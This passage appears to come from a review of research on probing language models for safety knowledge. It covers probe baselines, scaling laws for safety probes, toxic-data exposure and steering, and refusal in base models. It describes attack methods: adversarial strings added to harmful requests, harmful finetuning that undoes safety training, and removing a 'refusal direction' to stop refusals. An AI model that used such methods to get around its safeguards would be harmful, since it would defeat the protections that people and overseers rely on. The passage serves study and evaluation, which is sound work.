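Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested them mainly on Gemma 2 9B, using published autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million features. They trained each autoencoder probe on 16 or 128 features selected by mean difference. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the linear probe described above. To imitate a researcher who doesn't know in advance what will work, they chose the method with the best validation score for each task, both with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. Adding the autoencoder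 probes slightly lowered the average test score. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets.

The same study shows how much such a result depends on the baseline. When the autoencoder probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, their win rate against last-token probes rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

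*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference in means, 0.940 for a linear probe, and 0.695 for the autoencoder feature whose published description matched the concept. Using the training examples to choose the feature instead raised the autoencoder average to 0.917. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor descriptions, which another program had written, but a single well-chosen feature still did slightly worse than a linear probe.

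Jørgensen and Hansen later showed that features with better labels score much higher on AxBench's other test, which uses them to steer what a model writes. They did not rerun the classification test, so their result does not weaken the case for using ordinary probes as classifiers. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for suggesting what a probe has detected, though Kantamneni and colleagues could usually learn the same thing by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe gave its highest scores.

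### Few units and few labels

Researchers use "sparse" for probes that use few units, and sometimes for probes trained on few labelled examples. These properties are independent, so a probe can use one neuron and a million labels, or 4,096 activations and ten labels.

A dense probe with few labels can almost always fit its training data perfectly. With 4,096 weights, it can separate 100 passages however they are labeled, so high training accuracy doesn't show that the model represents safety. Restricting the probe to one neuron reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the researcher still searches through thousands of neurons. With five safe and five unsafe passages, a neuron unrelated to safety has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. Among 16,384 such neurons, about 130 would do so by luck. With 20 passages of each kind, the expected number is practically zero.

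Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that autoencoder features would help when labels are scarce, since a probe with a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to overfit. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no meaningful advantage at any size.

### Control labels

Even with plenty of labels, a probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their real task was to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these invented labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies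 selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network is marginally the most accurate on the real task, but it can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is the main argument for linear probes, and limiting the number of units serves the same purpose. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

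Another control shuffles all the labels at random. A probe trained on these labels should score at chance on new examples, since it has nothing to generalise from. If it scores higher, the test set has probably leaked into the training set. A more demanding version shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it for probes that predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful result when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling the labels within each position preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one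 model and 0.263 in the other.

The same design suits household chemicals. Suppose a balanced dataset covers 20 pairs of products. For ten of the pairs, 70% of the passages describe something unsafe, and for the other ten, 30% do. A probe trained on the real labels classifies 85% of new passages correctly. A control probe, trained and tested on labels shuffled within each pair, can still learn which pairs are usually unsafe, and scores 70%. The real probe beats guessing by 35 points, but only its 15-point lead over the control is evidence that the activations distinguish safe from unsafe passages about the same products. With 200 test passages, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about 8 points, so the true lead could be as small as 7.

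*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) also compares the real probe with its control by calculating the share of the control's errors that the real probe avoids. In the example, errors fall by half, from 30% to 15%. This measure is fairer than subtraction when the control's accuracy is already high, because a control at 90% leaves room for a lead of at most 10 points. The study also averages its control over ten random shuffles, which takes little compute and is worth copying.

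*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overstates what high selectivity shows when it takes it to indicate that the model genuinely encodes the property. In the example, the control rules out recognition of the product pair as the explanation, but not, say, a difference in passage length. Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels for parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A model's activations identify words very well, and this alone makes such labels easier to learn.

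### Simpler classifiers and new sources

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text, ignores their order and uses no language model. In AxBench it reached an average AUROC of 0.914, only 0.026 below the linear probe, so most of what the probes detected was evidently available from the vocabulary. This may be partly because one model wrote the positive examples and another wrote most of the negatives, and the two may favour different words. Wu and colleagues included some harder negatives in the test set, texts that used a related word in a different sense, but the classifier still did well.

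The two instructions about rinsing bleach contain exactly the same words. A bag-of-words classifier has to give both the same score, so it can't exceed 50% accuracy on a test set made of such pairs. A probe that is more accurate than that must be using information about the order of events.

Another baseline is a probe on a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but no training. Its activations still differ from word to word, so a probe can often learn a good deal from them. If the probe scores higher on the trained model, the difference comes from training, but that includes learning ordinary English. Isolating the effect of safety text requires a matched model trained without it. If the probe in the household example scored 85% on the original model and 83% on the matched one, safety text could account for only about two points, even if the probe scored far above the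 shuffled control.

Finally, the test set should include both safe and unsafe passages from a source that the training set didn't use. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A single autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The probe took its input from the last token, which tended to be a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human ones. A test set drawn from the same collection would not have revealed the problem. Likewise, if all the dangerous cleaning advice comes from a forum and all the safe advice from a health department, a probe can score well by distinguishing the two sources.

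Even a feature with a sensible meaning may not work on new kinds of data. In another task, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. On eight datasets with shifts of this kind, including other languages and altered names, autoencoder probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary linear probes.

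## What probes reveal about safety knowledge

Probes could still pick out medical tokens in the filtered medical models, even though the models scored around chance on medical exams. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that a model knows medicine.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford trained each probe on about two million labelled tokens and tried every layer. In their smallest models, token filtering made the probe clearly worse. As the models grew, the gap in probe performance between filtered and unfiltered models closed, even though the gap in medical loss widened.

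Their explanation is that the probe detects which tokens the model has trained on. A token-filtered model has been trained to predict ordinary words many times but most medical words hardly at all, so its internal states for the two groups should differ enough for a probe to separate them. The probe could therefore work even if the model has learned little about what the medical words mean, just as someone who can't read Greek can still pick out the Greek words on an English page.

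With so many labels, the probe may also have memorised some medical vocabulary, as Hewitt and Liang's probes did with their control labels. Testing on medical words that never appeared among the labels would show how much of the score comes from memorisation.

The filtered models' written answers also suggest that the models could recognize medical language but lacked medical knowledge. They used medical words when a question contained some, but almost always incorrectly. For example, one reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

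To test the explanation, the researchers trained probes to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease, using medRxiv, a collection of medical preprints. Both subjects are unfamiliar to a filtered model, so a probe can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse at this than probes on the unfiltered or document-filtered models, although probes on all the models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text.

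This supports the explanation, but the finer test covered only models with 61 million parameters. Token filtering also did the most damage on the medical versus non-medical task at that size, so the gap on the finer test might close with scale too. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the probes classified single tokens or whole documents.

Even neurology and infectious disease differ in vocabulary, since one field writes about seizures and the other about viruses. A test of protective knowledge needs a finer distinction still. In the household example, a tester could choose among these:

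| What the probe has to separate | What could be enough to succeed |
|---|---|
| Cleaning products from cooking | Unfamiliar words, if the filter removed one of the subjects |
| Text about bleach from text about drain cleaner | The usual vocabulary of each product |
| Safe from unsafe mixtures, with new products in the test set | Stored facts about what the products contain |

In the last row, the labels cover other products, so the probe can't have learned the answers from them. The information has to come from the model, unless the wording reveals the answer.

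### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text to the training data, whereas filtering experiments remove text and look for what is missing. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text from C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

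They expected the extra text to give the model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. Features in superposition have overlapping directions. The researchers defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means it is the same as another feature's direction or exactly opposite to it.

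When two features are entangled, editing one also changes the other. Suppose the direction for toxicity is (1, 0), the direction for politics is (0.8, 0.6), and the model's state is (3, 1). Both features then have a value of 3. Subtracting 2 along the toxicity direction changes the state to (1, 1), which lowers toxicity to 1 but also lowers politics to 1.4. The overlap between the directions (their dot product) is 0.8, so each unit of toxicity removed lowers politics by 0.8.

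Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in a toy model, a small Transformer with four dimensions in its residual stream. They trained it on simple repeating sequences that amounted to 12 features. Even the best arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions leaves at least two of them with an overlap of about 0.43, and in practice the typical value was about 0.8. When one group of sequences was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as the researchers added more of those sequences.

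They inferred the same effect in Olmo-1B from probes. For 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, they recorded the output of all 384 attention heads (parallel units that move information between tokens) at the last token. They trained a linear probe on each head and compared the model trained with no 4chan text to the one trained with 25%.

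Probes were on average 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the model whose training data included 4chan text. More attention heads also had especially high accuracy, which the researchers consider more important because their method of reducing toxicity changes only the most accurate heads. When they gave the models four examples in the prompt and asked whether a statement was toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text.

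A difference of about one point is small, and probe accuracy measures entanglement only indirectly. A probe can become more accurate because two features overlap less or because the model has learned more about the statements. 4chan text contains many toxic remarks about the groups in ToxiGen, but also a lot of other informal writing about those groups. Adding the same amount of text from a politer forum would help separate the effect of the toxic remarks from that of the informal writing. It would also control for the amount of training, which grew along with the 4chan share.

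### Easier to detoxify

The more interesting result concerns what happened when the researchers tried to make the models less toxic. They used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts the activations of selected heads along a chosen direction while the model writes. They shifted 30 heads at three strengths and had an automatic tool, Perspective API, rate the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They also measured cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text, to see how much the steering damaged the model. The results on ToxiGen prompts were as follows:

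| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and had a much lower loss. Toxicity under steering was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares.

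The same steering strength did more damage to the model with 4chan text, so it is fairer to compare the models at roughly equal loss. On ToxiGen, where lower scores are better, the model with 4chan text still has a large advantage, scoring 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the other model scores 19.8 at 2.88. The advantage disappears on a second set of prompts, unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations, where the model with 4chan text scores 14.3 and the other scores 13.3. One possible reason is that the statements for the probes also came from ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, they would suit ToxiGen best.

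Like steering, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, worked better after exposure to toxic text. It left the clean model at 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% model at 27.5. With ordinary finetuning on good examples, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. A gap of 7.5 points on 200 requests could easily be due to chance.

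### Why the two results are compatible

The medical experiment suggests that a model can recognise a subject even after filtering has removed most of the text about it. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that exposure improves recognition. Rathi and Radford argue that these findings don't conflict, because the tasks differ. Filtering medicine out of the data leaves medical words unfamiliar, and a probe can use that unfamiliarity. A toxic sentence mostly consists of words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so the probe can't rely much on unfamiliarity and has to detect how the words combine.

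The sizes of the effects are also consistent with both results. The model with no 4chan text was only about one point worse on the average probe, so it too could recognise a fair amount of toxicity. The neurology result matches Li and colleagues' finding, since exposure helped when both classes came from within the filtered subject.

If this account is right, removing slurs token by token from the pretraining text should leave a model whose activations make sentences with slurs easy to detect. Insults made of ordinary words should be harder to detect. Safety knowledge resembles the second case. A filter that removed every warning about mixing bleach and vinegar would still leave the model familiar with "bleach", "vinegar" and "mix", because all three are common words.

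### How many labels a probe needs

A probe may also score poorly because it was trained on too few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels affects probe scores. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. Because they studied base models, post-training doesn't complicate their main results.

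Most public safety datasets were unsuitable for this because probes either scored near the maximum with 32 labels or were still improving when the labels ran out. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets, which cover false statements, agreement with false claims, violations of a content policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals), and harmful instructions hidden in data. Each dataset consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the true statement says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one says that he served in the United States Marine Corps.

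They measured error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so a probe that guesses has an error of 0.5. With a million labels, error fell as a power of model size:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22, so each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14%. It fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and chance:

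$$E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 - E(N))\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is a constant, here 3,400. The fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. Each label counts in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so a probe on a larger model needs fewer labels. When the researchers fitted each model separately, the probe on the smallest model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor, and the probe on the largest needed 240.

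Putting numbers into the formula gives these AUROC values:

| Labels | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The formula's typical error on this family was 0.03, and its worst was 0.115, but the pattern is clear enough to affect how to interpret a probe score. A researcher who tested the 7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 labels would get a score of about 0.68 and might conclude that the model barely represents the difference between true and false statements. With a million labels, the score for the same model reaches 0.90.

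Models should therefore be compared using probes trained on the same number of labels. If a filtered model's probe had 1,000 labels and the unfiltered model's had 10,000, that difference alone could produce a gap of 0.18 in their scores. The probes also need enough labels to detect lost knowledge. With 100 labels, nearly every probe in the table scores close to chance, so a filter could remove a lot of knowledge without visibly changing the score.

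The gap between models of different sizes depends on how many labels their probes are trained on, even when every probe gets the same number. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the gap is 0.08 with 100 labels, 0.26 with 1,000 and 0.12 with a million. Plotting the whole curve for each model is safer, because it shows whether the models differ in their floors or only in how quickly their probes approach them.

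The results also depend on the type of probe. The figures above are for a complex probe that reads every layer at every token, which Wu and Wei compared with an ordinary linear probe on the last token. With 32 labels on the largest model, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the complex probe overtook the linear one at about 9,100 labels. A researcher who tried only the complex probe on a small dataset would underestimate what the model represents.

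Both formulas also fitted the other families and tasks, but with different constants. Each doubling in model size multiplied the error on false statements by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Two models of equal size from different developers can therefore give quite different probe scores, for reasons that may be unrelated to safety text. Some families also had few sizes to fit. OLMo-3 had only two, so its fit does not test the formula, because a line can pass through any two points.

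### What the labels measure

For the dataset of false statements, Wu and Wei kept whole relations, such as who is married to whom, out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on statements about military service contains no information about anyone's spouse, so that information must come from the model.

The probe may still not have found a representation of truth. Two of the test relations contain spelling clues. One pair, for example, gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as either Gen'ichi or Angelo, and a reader who has never heard of him can pick the right one. The probe may also detect how expected the final words are, as Gurnee and colleagues suspected of their probe for false statements. The model's log-probability for those words would be a useful baseline.

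In the dataset on agreement with false claims, a user states something true or false, and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. The label depends only on whether the claim is false, so a probe that detects falsehood would score well even if the model represented nothing about the assistant's agreement. Similarly, the jailbreak labels depend on whether the hidden request is harmful, not on whether the model would comply.

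Wu and Wei also tested some checkpoints from OLMo-3's pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe's error on false statements was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. The relevant information evidently became easier to read during pretraining. Because there was no control domain, we can't tell from this result which text was responsible. The probe was also tested on facts about spouses and army careers rather than on safety knowledge.

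Post-training lowered the error further, from 0.111 to 0.096 with a million labels, and by more with 1,000 labels, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. A probe on a post-trained model can therefore overstate how easy the same information was to read after pretraining, especially when labels are scarce.

### What remains behind a refusal

Post-training can also change a model's replies without removing its earlier knowledge. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One copy received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on 1,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests and then received the same safety training. Both copies ended up with attack success rates near zero on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

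The method uses a Jacobian lens, a mathematical transformation that converts the model's state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of words. It needs no labels because it doesn't train a classifier. The researchers took the top 20 words at four points in each reply to 800 harmful prompts. A language model then judged whether each word was relevant to the request and what role it played. The researchers counted words for harmful goals or methods, and put words for recognising or controlling a hazard in separate categories.

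The models that had previously undergone harmful training had more words for harmful goals and methods, on average, at all three sizes. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and larger in the middle and later layers. When both copies then went through the same new round of harmful training, attack success at first rose faster in the copy that had undergone such training before. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore differ in how easily harmful training undoes their safety training.

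The difference in word counts is small. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra harmful word in every nine lists. Its size also depends on which lens is used. For one training run of that model, the difference was 0.121 with the standard lens, 0.052 with a simpler one, and 0.302 when both copies shared a lens fitted to the original model. With the simpler lens, the smallest model showed no difference.

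The counted words also may not represent a readiness to cause harm. In one example, the researchers read the word "phishing" from a model that was refusing a request, and they classified it as a method of deception. But a model might well produce the same word when it recognises a phishing request in order to refuse it. The judge received only the prompt, the type of hazard and the word, so it had no information about what the model was using the word for. Human checkers confirmed that 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms were relevant, but that check didn't cover how the model was using them.

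The researchers also read each copy's states from the refusals it wrote itself, so the counts could differ just because one copy tended to name the crime while the other simply apologised. Giving both copies the same reply to process would remove this difference. Training a third copy first on harmless answers about the same subjects would show whether the harmful content mattered or only the extra practice with those subjects.

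Yang and colleagues introduced the harmful examples through finetuning. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure what the model learned in pretraining, but it is still another reason not to take a refusal as a sign that hazardous knowledge is gone.

### From readable to used

In all of these experiments, the model may not use the information that a probe detects. In the token-filtered models, for example, the difference between medical and non-medical words may only be a side effect of training on one group and not the other.

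The usual reply is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. If $v$ is the direction found by a probe, scaled to length one, a researcher can either push the state along it or remove it:

$$h_{\text{pushed}} = h - s\,v, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the push. Li and colleagues' steering is of the first kind, and it makes their probe results much more convincing. Pushing along a direction for toxicity made the models less toxic, so the direction affects what they write. Wu and Wei measured only how well probes can read the activations, and Yang and colleagues changed their models through further training, which affects much more than the words they counted. Greater access to harmful concepts may have made the re-exposed models more vulnerable, or the greater access and the vulnerability may be separate effects of the earlier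 harmful training.

Interventions also have weaknesses, most obviously damage to the model's other abilities. Strong steering raised the loss of the model with 10% 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. Part of the fall in toxicity might therefore come from the text being garbled. Steering the same distance along a random direction would give a baseline for this effect, though ideally the strength would be adjusted until the loss is the same.

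A strong push along the direction may also move the model into states that never occur in normal use. A change in output then shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the direction is a better test of whether it does, because removal adds nothing new to the model's activations. Replacing the value along that direction with one from a similar harmless prompt is better still, because both values come from the model's normal operation.

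If switching off a neuron changes nothing, the model may still use the information that neuron carries. The model may hold several copies of the information, or a later layer may compute it again from the words. That may be why switching off a single French-detecting neuron made so little difference to the largest model in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment.

A model may use information that does not amount to knowledge. For example, a token-filtered model could learn to refuse whenever it encounters unfamiliar words, and removing the direction that marks those words might then stop the refusals. That would show that the model relied on the signal, but the model still would not have learned how people catch botulism.

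For the household example, a convincing test would intervene on two matched models, one trained with safety pages and one without. The researcher would train a probe on each model with the same number of labels and test it on mixtures the labels don't cover. They would then remove the probe's direction and count how often each model warns against mixing bleach with toilet bowl cleaner. If the safety pages taught the model something it uses, removing the direction should reduce warnings mainly in the model trained on those pages, without making that model's answers about removing limescale worse.

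## Refusal in models that have had no safety training

Warnings and refusals are harder to count before post-training, because a base model only continues a document and may not answer the question in it. The researcher has to supply a context that a refusal would naturally follow, and that context can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

### Giving the model something to refuse

These tests usually put the request in a dialogue template, with one line labelled as the user's and the next, labelled as the assistant's, left blank for the model to complete. This makes the results easy to compare with those of a chat model, but the "assistant" label also affects the reply. Assistants in most text are polite and law-abiding, so a refusal to help with a robbery is a fairly likely continuation. If the same speaker were labelled a henchman, the model would probably refuse less often.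 A refusal in this test therefore shows how the model predicts an assistant would respond, and the model may not refuse in other kinds of text.

In a second method, the researcher rewrites a harmful request as the opening of a document with no assistant in it, such as "Bleach cleans even better if you mix it with", and a judge decides whether the model's continuation is harmful. "Vinegar" would be harmful, but "cold water" would not. Researchers usually call the share of harmful continuations the attack success rate, even if nobody has tried to trick the model. This rate is only indirectly related to refusal, because a model can get a low rate by warning the reader, but also by changing the subject, writing nonsense or ending the document.

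The researcher can also compare likelihoods, much as in cloze scoring. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the opening words of a refusal and $c$ the opening words of a compliant reply. The refusal margin is

$$m(x) = \ln p(r \mid x) - \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives "I'm sorry, but I can't" a probability of 0.004 and "Sure, here is" 0.02 after a harmful request, and 0.0002 and 0.05 after a harmless one. The margins, or log ratios of the first probability to the second, are −1.61 and −5.52. Compliance is more likely in both cases, so a test that looks only at the most likely reply would probably find no refusals. But the margin is 3.91 nats higher for the harmful request, so the model does treat the two differently.

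This measure depends on the chosen wording, so it misses refusals from a model that tends to refuse with a different phrase, such as "That's dangerous". Adding up the probabilities of several typical refusals helps, and so does repeating the comparison with different names for the speaker. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests disappears when "assistant" is changed to "shopkeeper", the difference came largely from the template.

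When the model writes a full reply, someone also has to decide whether it is a refusal. The simplest way is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". This search would count "I'm sorry to hear about your sink, try bleach and vinegar" as a refusal and miss "That mixture gives off a toxic gas". In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out that matching phrases detects memorised refusals but ignores whether the reply is coherent or harmful, so they had a second model check each reply for harmful content.

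The two measures can differ a lot in small models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model by adding automatically generated strings to harmful requests. On one set of requests, 90% of the replies contained no refusal phrase, but a judge found that only 21% complied. Most of the other replies presumably neither refused nor complied. Base models drift off the subject more easily than chat models, so the gap could well be larger for them.

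### Refusals before chat training

A 2024 experiment used the template method on three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). The researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and generated replies by always choosing the most probable next token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase. They did the same with a chat model derived from each base model. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and chat training raised this to 90%.

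These averages cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how selective the models were. A confused model that says "I'm sorry, I don't understand" to everything would also score well. But many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read much like a chat model's, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation for those two.

The chat template probably still helps produce the refusals. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with its official chat template, so the researchers renamed the second speaker from "model" to "assistant". That was a reasonable fix, but "assistant" is also more likely than "model" to suggest a refusal.

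Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal in 13 chat models. In the 2024 experiment, researchers computed this direction in each base model and in its chat model, as the difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless instructions in 32 pairs. Adding either version to a base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and could make it refuse harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction stopped nearly all of the base model's refusals.

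The removal is the better evidence of the two, and it suggests that the Qwen and Gemma base models already used much the same internal signal for refusal as the chat models. The signal might not be specific to refusal, though, because a direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions may partly represent harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Pretraining may have taught the model to recognise harmful requests and to predict that an assistant would decline them, and chat training may have strengthened the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it.

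### Chatbot text in the training data

One objection is that these weren't base models in the full sense. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the web now contains many transcripts in which an AI declines a request. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released later. If their training data contained thousands of such transcripts, they learned to refuse by imitating a chatbot, and ordinary warnings and advice may have contributed little.

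Developers may also have added similar text on purpose. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and mixed in instructions with answers. It isn't known whether they did the same for its predecessor, Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. This could also produce refusals, because having fewer examples of people going along with harmful requests makes a refusal a relatively more likely continuation.

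A model doesn't need ChatGPT transcripts to learn to refuse in this setting. The best evidence is LLaMA 1, which refused about half of the harmful requests even though its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Other researchers reported refusals from the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022, also before ChatGPT's release.

LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat model, Vicuna, often included long explanations of why the request was wrong. Adding the refusal direction from LLaMA's own activations often produced what the researchers called an incompetent refusal, a reply that the model doesn't understand or isn't able to help. The base model may have learned this from people online, who often say "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how to". Such a reply counts as a refusal in a phrase search, but it's weak evidence of protective knowledge,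 because someone who says they don't know how to do something may have no objection to doing it.

The internal evidence was also weaker than for the newer models. Removing the refusal direction from LLaMA 1 didn't stop it from refusing harmful requests. Removing Vicuna's own refusal direction stopped its refusals, but removing the base model's direction from Vicuna did not. Chat training may therefore have created a new refusal mechanism in Vicuna, whereas in Qwen and Gemma it seems to have strengthened an existing one. Two possible reasons for the difference are chatbot text in the pretraining data and the lower capability of LLaMA 1, which sometimes only repeated the instruction.

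A follow-up check on Pythia 12B, which was trained on a text collection from 2020, shows how much the template can affect refusal rates. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the template had only bare labels for the user and the assistant, and 100% when it opened with a sentence describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of the refusals were incompetent, and again there is no figure for harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the model refused selectively. The main experiment left out the opening sentence when testing LLaMA 1 to avoid giving the model too much of a hint.

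Comparing models from different years can't isolate the effect of chatbot text, because model size, data quality and training methods also changed. A better test would train two matched models, with chatbot transcripts removed from one model's data. If both refused equally often under a plain template, and gave reasons that fit the request, the refusals would have to come from other text. The filter used to remove transcripts would also need to catch refusals quoted in news articles, because a model can learn the same phrases from those.

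### Putting refusals into the pretraining text

A developer can also add refusals to the pretraining data deliberately, so that the model is known to have seen some. In their safety pretraining experiment, Maini and colleagues took web documents that a classifier had rated as highly harmful and had a language model turn them into dialogues. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines, explains why, and offers an alternative if there is one. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, such as student and teacher. This should make the refusals depend less on the word "assistant", though testing that would require prompts with speaker labels that don't appear in the training data.

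The researchers also had the dialogues rewritten as articles about why the requests were harmful, to cover ideas that don't fit well in a dialogue. They then tested 1.7-billion-parameter base models on harmful requests rephrased as text for the models to complete. The attack success rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining.

Neither model had been through instruction tuning, so this large difference must come from pretraining. The second model didn't necessarily refuse in the other 89% of cases. The added data included rewritten harmful documents as well as refusals, so the model may often have continued a harmful opening by discussing the risks. That might be better than refusing, but a researcher would have to read or classify the replies to know which of the two the model learned.

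The paper's better-known result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, is about a later stage. Those models had been through instruction tuning with safety examples and then further training on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. Maini and colleagues used the same measure to work out what each type of data contributed:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after finetuning |
|---|---|
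| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Adding tags to harmful passages lowered the rate to about 8%. The tags work with a text generation method that avoids continuations likely to be followed by a tag.

The second row is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour in order to resist it, but the difference of five percentage points between the two training runs could also be due to chance. The refusal dialogues and the moral lessons lowered the rate by 8.5 and 5.1 points respectively, but the researchers added them in a fixed order, so these figures depend on what the training data already contained. If the researchers had added the moral lessons first, the table might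 have shown a larger drop for the lessons and a smaller one for the dialogues.

### Models that label their own text

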